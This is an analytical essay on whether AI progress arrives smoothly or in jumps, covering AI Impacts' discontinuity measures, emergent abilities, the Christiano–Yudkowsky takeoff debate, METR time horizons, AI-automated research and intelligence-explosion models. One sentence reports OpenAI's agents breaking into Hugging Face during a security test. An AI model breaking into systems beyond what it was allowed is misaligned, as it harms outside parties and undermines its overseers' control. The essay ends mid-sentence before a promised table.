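AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, advances that arrived much earlier than the previous trend would have put them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures their size in years:

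discontinuity = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

The group ignores anything under ten years and calls a jump of a hundred years or more large.

The best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the version of AlexNet trained only on the contest's own images got 16.4%. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the first year and fell by 9.4 in the second. At the earlier pace, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of that pace.

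That calculation treats every point of error as equally hard to remove, but cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The logarithm or reciprocal of the error rate may be a fairer scale.

| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | About 3 years |
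| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | About 4 years |
| 1 / error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | About 6 years |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports the same three results and concludes that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity. This is weak evidence of smoothness because the trend is calculated from only two contests. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 1.4 percentage points higher, the first result would have been a jump of almost ten years.

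Other technologies have jumped much further. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and finds 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. Only ten events both caused a jump of more than a century and clearly broke an established trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in message speed. But particle accelerators, the capacity of telecommunications lines, and American syphilis deaths after the arrival of penicillin show no ten-year jump. AI Impacts picked its trends partly because people had suggested that they jumped, so it treats its counts as an upper bound on how common jumps are.

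Chess programs improved very steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the ratings of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump equaled four years of progress. It came in 2008, when the association that ran the ratings moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program appeared.

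Go is harder to classify. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than 30 years to get from beating human beginners to beating everyone, and spent most of that time at amateur levels. By about 2011 the best programs played like strong amateurs, and they improved slowly for several years. Then AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and a later version beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on a single machine, so the extra hardware it used in matches doesn't explain the jump.

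Yudkowsky argued, in a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo introduced little that was new in AI but still broke the trend in Go. If so, the number of new ideas in a program is a poor guide to how much better it will perform. According to Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts listed Go as a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. AI Impacts' main collection of case studies has no figure for Go.

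### Smooth error, sudden abilities

For language models, the smoothest measure of progress is the loss, which Kaplan and colleagues found falls steadily as training compute grows, but particular abilities can jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On short sums, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

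Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the jump comes from how answers are marked. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, and makes its mistakes independently, scores p^10. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 0.1% to 2.8%, which looks like little progress. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score to 35%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, its improvement looked gradual. They also made image-recognition networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing harsh measures. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two strict marking rules.

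Strict scoring explains many of these jumps, but a strict score is often the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. There may also be real thresholds. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that no measure of AI ability has a fixed unit. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. We can say that a new model is better than an old one, but the size of the leap depends on the test. AlexNet's three, four or six years are a small example. If Lewis is right, the question of whether AI ability in general has grown smoothly has no answer, though we can still ask it about a particular test, or about FLOP and dollars, which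 have fixed units.

Emergent abilities appear when somebody runs a known design with more compute. That is closer to the opposite of what the small-team model predicts, though their suddenness may look like support for it.

### The 2021 argument over takeoff

Paul Christiano set out the case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy.

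His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that does a valuable job very well, somebody will probably build one that does it slightly worse, because companies will pay for that one too. He thought sudden leaps happen mostly where few people are trying. This challenges the small-team model, because the weaker products would alert everyone else before the small team finished. The model could still hold if the missing design is worth almost nothing until it is complete.

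Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a long debate on this question between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only modest economic effects until very late, partly because regulation would keep it out of industries such as housing and medicine. Then some system would cross a threshold. He compared this to a nuclear pile, which fizzles just below the critical point and runs away just above it, and to the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for science, so a small change in what it selected for could have a huge effect on science. He argued that AI companies differ because they look for usefulness at every step.

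Christiano also held that slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, since weaker systems would have large effects before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects further in the future.

They also disagreed about Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's leap, and that fast progress had been possible because so little money had gone into Go before. He asked what Yudkowsky would expect a graph of chess ability to look like. The chess record supports Christiano here, since programmers had competed hard at chess for decades and their programs' ratings rose without large jumps.

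Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because their views implied similar things about the next few years. Their clearest recorded disagreement was over whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-standard results in July 2025. That outcome favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, while a failure would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. This is modest evidence, and both had thought success unlikely. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and in 2025 both systems solved five problems and missed the hardest.

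The main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is still open. World output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, and no AI has crossed a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky described. Companies have sold weak systems on an enormous scale while building stronger ones, as Christiano expected. Economic growth has barely changed, as Yudkowsky expected, but Christiano's view didn't require a change by 2026.

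### The faster trend since 2024

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of recent AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and runs each model several times on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model itself usually does several times faster than a person.

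In a January update with more long tasks, METR (2026) put the horizon of the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it was 320 minutes, with a wide interval of 170 to 729. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

The change of pace roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without this written reasoning. Even GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Up to GPT-4, horizons with and without written reasoning grew at similar rates. Since then, METR's horizons, which include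 written reasoning, have grown about twice as fast as those without it. The two studies use different tasks, but written reasoning seems to account for a large part of the speed-up.

On AI Impacts' scale this is still a small discontinuity. Two years of doubling every 89 days gives 8.2 doublings. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time at about 210 days. At that pace, 8.2 doublings would take 4.7 years, so the models would end up 2.7 years ahead of the old trend. This lead built up over many releases, so the trend steepened without a break. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, yet he saw no very large jumps.

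Some of the extra steepness may come from measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A slightly better model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes much more improvement. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, when the trend seemed to speed up.

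That can't be the whole explanation, because the fast growth continued beyond 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is a doubling about every 113 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also found the pace fairly secure, because allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are much less certain, since a systematic error in those human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. He could not test whether METR's better human experts had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change.

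Epoch AI found a speed-up on three other measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused reinforcement learning on those subjects because a computer can check the answers, so progress may have sped up less in abilities that are harder to check.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent growth has been tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold before, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Its explanation is that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their compute spending. METR's older tasks can't show whether growth has slowed, because METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, a warning it added in May 2026 along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's newest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026),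 describes public models' abilities in AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. There is some evidence against a slowdown at Anthropic, where METR estimates that abilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Paid freelance projects

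The benchmark introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

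The best score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, but there is no earlier trend to show whether that was a jump. Fable 5.2 was, however, ahead of the pace set during that period. The best score had risen by roughly 18.5 points in the eleven months to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Fable 5.2 then added about 20 points in two months, reaching its score about ten months earlier than a straight-line continuation of the previous pace would have.

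The lead is smaller when measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The odds grew about tenfold in the first eleven months and 2.6-fold in the next two. At the earlier rate, 2.6-fold growth would have taken between four and five months, so by this measure Fable 5.2 was less than three months early. Both estimates of the lead are rough because the earlier trend rests on only two points.

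The marking also matters here, because a project with one broken part is of little use to a client and so counts as a failure. Suppose every project has 20 parts and all of them must be good enough. A success rate of 2.5% then means the agent gets each part right about 83% of the time, and 41.3% means about 96%. The failure rate per part fell from about 17% to 4% in one year, which is a big improvement but looks far less like a change from useless to useful.

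### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest candidate for a jump is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one of these problems a year, so this is a discontinuity of more than 33 years on AI Impacts' scale, far larger than any other recent candidate. Even at the record pace of four a year, resolving 32 would have taken eight years.

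The models' underlying mathematical ability rose in visible stages. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier and nearly matched the world's best high-school competitors in 2025. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A count of famous problems solved would have shown almost none of this progress, because a mostly correct proof doesn't solve a problem.

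The jump is smaller when measured against a list of less famous problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a website that tracks Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier and someone had only just noticed or checked the proof. OpenAI published results on 372 problems on a single day, 6 October 2026, which would take between five and six years at the website's pace. The lists differ, so this comparison shows only roughly how much the baseline matters.

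Publishing everything at once also made progress look more sudden than the work behind it was. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and got results on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for exceptions. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

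At that price, a small team can now do a great deal of mathematics. On 20 November a single Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But those models came from one of the best-funded labs in the world.

### Spending and effects

In the small-team model, a leap in ability comes from ordinary inputs. AlexNet comes closest to this, since it ran on two gaming cards, but the supply of labelled pictures had just grown about a hundredfold. AlphaGo, the reasoning models and the mathematical results of 2026 all came from companies that could spend heavily. Because well-funded companies can produce leaps too, leaps alone give the model little support.

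Nobody has seen a sudden leap in training compute that would explain these advances either. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so even a very large jump equals only a few years of growth. To be ten years ahead of the trend, a project would need nearly ten million times the expected compute. A project with ten thousand times the expected compute would be less than six years ahead, and AI Impacts would leave it off the list. A jump of a year or two could give a team a decisive lead in AI, so the absence of ten-year jumps doesn't rule out the model's claim that the first team to succeed will be ahead of everyone else.

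Effects on the world have lagged behind measured ability. The shock to the mathematics profession was immediate, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly, but the gain is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them.

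Office work shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates of the length of task a model can complete with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while real projects depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people.

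The slow effects of AI are only limited evidence against the small-team model. Today's systems change the world when people use them, and people need time to learn, check and reorganise. Yudkowsky's seed AI would not depend on people adopting it, so how quickly offices adopt chatbots is poor evidence of how fast it would act.

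## Has AI begun to improve itself as the model said?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and finish some research tasks without help. An outside assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of these agents. The small-team model predicted that AI would help to build better AI, but through one program rewriting itself in a basement. The real process involves companies with thousands of staff and has so far taken months and years.

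### The feedback loop as an equation

In Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, a seed AI would keep redesigning itself and go straight past human level. Each redesign would make the AI a better designer but also use up some of the easier improvements, so the plan depends on the first effect outweighing the second.

Economists who study innovation have an equation for this balance. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research and development (R&D). The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort that goes into it, then A improves at the speed

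dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Software here means algorithms, data and code, and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the effort E makes progress 2^λ times as fast. A larger β means improvements get harder to find more quickly as the software gets better.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting E = kA into the equation, where k is a constant, and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

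(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to software research. In Epoch AI's plainer definition, r is 1 if doubling all the research effort to date doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples it. A software intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of the kind that occurs when r is above 1, driven by better software alone.

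Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three branches of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They start from an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The table compares this case with two lower values of r, keeping β at 1.01.

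| Returns (r) | 1st doubling | 3rd doubling | 5th doubling | 9th doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 2.6 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 6.0 months | 7.9 months | 13.8 months | 76 months |

Nine doublings make the software about 500 times as good. If r is 1.39, progress by then is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If r is 0.8, the ninth doubling takes three times as long as the first. Yudkowsky expected the gains from his self-optimizing compiler to fade in this way.

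The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ and β were both a third as large, r would still be 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up would take about four years and more than 25 doublings. The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because the first row of the table would then fit infinitely many doublings into 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than anything in the table.

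The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The central values for the three branches range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one to 0.38. The underlying study measured research effort by counting the people who published in each branch, so it missed anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

### How much of the research AI does

No company has handed all its research to AI, so nobody can measure the full effect of AI improving itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training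 runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI's researchers chose the agents' tasks, so these may be easier for AI than research in general. People still steer much of the longer work. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

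The amount of AI labour has grown much faster than its success rate. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October that had reached $2,400. This growth is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

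Very little of this labour goes into high-level planning. The agents mostly write code, solve technical problems and monitor training runs, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few still came.

Anthropic reports similar changes. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can write a lot of unnecessary code. A better measure, which Chan and colleagues quote, is the share of R&D work that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

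### Is AI progress itself any faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and its baseline is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

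Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of ability. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI's help adds about 0.8 of a year's progress, at the old pace, to each new year. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

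Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want to help its competitors. In August, it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. On that indicator, Anthropic and METR disagreed more about how to describe the speed-up than about its size.

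A near-doubling of the pace can also happen without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code as late as January 2025, so people must have done nearly all the work behind that acceleration. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the more recent speed-up comes on top of the earlier one. But another new training method could have caused part of it too.

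### A company instead of a seed AI

An AI agent at OpenAI or Anthropic changes the training code, data or practice tasks for a later model, whereas a seed AI would rewrite itself. People and other agents test the changes, and the company uses the successful ones in a new training run, which can take three months or more. This is closer to Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool. But UberTool was far ahead of everyone else, and at least two real companies are doing this at once.

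These companies bring enormous numbers of AI workers to the task. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, a model used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's models would do 20 million researcher-days of work each day, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that the models are as good as expert researchers, which they aren't yet, and that OpenAI uses all this capacity for research. Still, a small team with the same model could run only as many AI researchers as its own chips allowed.

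People can also interrupt the process. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls. In August new security rules cut the computing used for experiments with its Astra model by 59% in a week, but researchers filled about 85% of the gap with work on other models. Slowing one line of research may therefore just shift computing to another.

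Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI is not yet designing and building its own successors unaided, and that this outcome is "not inevitable".

### Does compute limit the loop?

The equation treats research as labour, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Researchers disagree about how much extra labour helps without more chips. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it had seen, to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough.

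Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace compute in research. In their first model, labour replaces compute easily, and extra AI researchers could keep progress accelerating. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and in this model labour can hardly replace compute at all. A lab with a fixed amount of compute would then gain little from adding researchers. More efficient software doesn't remove this limit, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion.

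Another reason to expect a limit is that some improvements depend on scale. If much of the past gain came from running the Transformer at larger scales, then progress that required more chips is counted as researchers' work in existing estimates of r. Forethought calculates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Without another discovery as large as the Transformer, progress on fixed hardware would be much slower still.

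Faster software progress would instead raise r. Several estimates of r assume that software improves threefold a year, but the Epoch AI essay now puts the rate closer to tenfold. Tenfold growth means about 2.1 times as many doublings a year, which would roughly double r. The move from 7 months to 13 would cancel most of that increase, leaving r about where it started but more uncertain. The essay forecasts that compute will be a strong limit, but still puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at roughly 15% once AI research is automated.

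AI researchers might also get more from their existing chips by choosing better experiments. If a lab's ideas work one time in ten and AI raises that to two in ten, the lab gets twice as many successes from the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI was, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

Small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other changes look good only at large scale. Training on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time with a network as weak as GPT-2, so nobody could have learned its value from small networks alone. But some improvements, especially better data and practice tasks, may need less compute to find, and agents can quickly test many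 changes to AI software to see which ones work.

Forethought adds that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If larger computers keep making new methods possible, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find with many more chips. Both this argument and the assumption that future methods will resemble past ones are speculative.

Training time could be a problem even with plenty of chips. With r at 1.39, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, less than a single three-month training run. To keep up that pace, companies would have to train existing models further instead of starting new ones, or make the runs much shorter, and nobody knows how far either approach can go.

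### Could a rapid phase still come?

A slow start doesn't rule out a fast phase later. Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long tasks, done one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. With 50 tasks automated, the project goes twice as fast. With 90 it goes ten times as fast, and with 99 a hundred times. Automating nine of the last ten tasks therefore multiplies the speed as much as automating the first 90 did. Steady growth in what AI can do might speed up research mildly for years and then enormously.

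*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar idea, in which better AI supplies more labour per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the paper leaves out limits on training and experiments. If the last few tasks include waiting for a training run, the speed-up stops there, however clever the AI is. OpenAI has already warned that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and that compute may become a tighter limit.

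No measurement so far can settle which of these will happen. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from AI haven't reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. They expect AI to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028, based on extending the recent trend in METR's time horizons. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Chan and colleagues also cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028.

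A rapid phase would show that Yudkowsky was right about the mechanism but wrong about where it would happen. It could also revive his claim that whoever succeeded first would pull ahead of everyone else. Recently, a different company has taken the lead in AI about every four months. At ten times the current pace, a company four months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace, and rivals copying its methods would have to work ten times as fast to keep the gap from growing.

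## Could a small team still build general AI cheaply?

Byrnes thinks a small team could still build general AI cheaply. In *Foom & Doom 1* he accepts that the leading AI systems took enormous amounts of computing power, data and labour, but he attributes this to language models being the wrong kind of program. He expects somebody to find a different kind that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train, and he expects it to go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. Some of his predictions about language models already look wrong, but his central claim is much harder to test because it is about a design that nobody has found.

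### From the cortex to a graphics card

Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million copies of one small circuit, each with roughly six layers of cells, which together run a single learning algorithm that starts out random. He thinks this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. For readers who doubt that, he argues instead from the whole brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and people. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution had selected for none of them.

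So an algorithm that can do everything people do exists, and Byrnes argues that this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" can't be hugely complicated. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that learns languages and founds companies, but existing simulations can't do anything close to that.

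An AI with this core would also not need engineers to adapt it to new jobs. Today's AI systems usually need that work for each new use. Many researchers expect AI to take it over, but Byrnes expects it to become unnecessary. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone running a research project first.

His hardware estimate is a guess based on his view of what the brain computes. He thinks one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run an AI with human ability and speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute developers used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so such an AI would take about 2 × 10^22. That is a fifth of what Moravec's estimate implies for the first thirty years of a human life.

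A gaming card doing 10^14 FLOP per second would need more than six years for that. Byrnes allows many months for a single card, so he must have an even smaller total or a faster card in mind. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each do about 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, ten would finish in 2 × 10^22 / 10^16 = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he predicts. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $11,000.

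Byrnes's boldest premise is that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, superintelligence will be between 0 and 30 person-years of research away. Ten people could do that research in three years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of work between those two points.

Byrnes's number is so low because of how he expects the AI to learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early, but he expects it to level off around what people already know. His AI would learn more like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that applied AlphaGo Zero's method to several games. It would have to reach human understanding from scratch, and whatever got it that far would probably take it further. Its developers could then make it bigger and faster, or run many copies that share what they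 learn.

### Why he discounts the record

A scaling law describes one kind of network. Byrnes points out that LSTMs and Transformers already follow different curves, and he expects a new kind of learning to follow a very different one. He thinks developers have been using computing power and "schlep" (tedious work) to make up for a missing idea. He also thinks language models went through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and compute, and that the AI he envisions wouldn't share that dependence.

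This is consistent, but it means that no amount of spending on language models can be evidence against Byrnes's view. The record of people who looked for the missing idea is more relevant. Numenta began with much the same theory of the cortex in 2005, and Byrnes says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. He hopes they keep failing, because he thinks success would probably kill everyone. Their failure shows that the idea is hard to find, but not how much computing power it would need.

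### Would somebody have found it already?

Byrnes concedes that a valuable technology rarely makes a sudden leap that it could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new baseball bat shape that became popular in 2025, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases and bats are poor comparisons with AI because hardly anyone was spending billions to improve them. The chain reaction is a better comparison because physicists had to understand the nucleus before they could produce one, and AI may require a similar understanding of learning.

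A stronger objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that somebody will have a worse version of the new AI before anyone has a complete one, and developers will probably combine it with language models and run it on a large cluster. The commenter expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. A simple design can also take a long time to develop. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took years of research.

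Byrnes asks what could keep the new AI near human level for long if it is easy to make it bigger, faster and more numerous. The commenter answers that early versions would use computing power inefficiently, perhaps needing a thousand times as much as a human lifetime of thought, and that people would take a while to close that gap.

We can estimate how much this matters from the commenter's figures for Go. AlphaGo Zero gained two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in compute. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above it. The commenter estimates that closing this gap of 5.5 would take very roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. The table applies this range to Byrnes's guess and to a version a thousand times less efficient, assuming H100s run at full speed and cost $2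 an hour.

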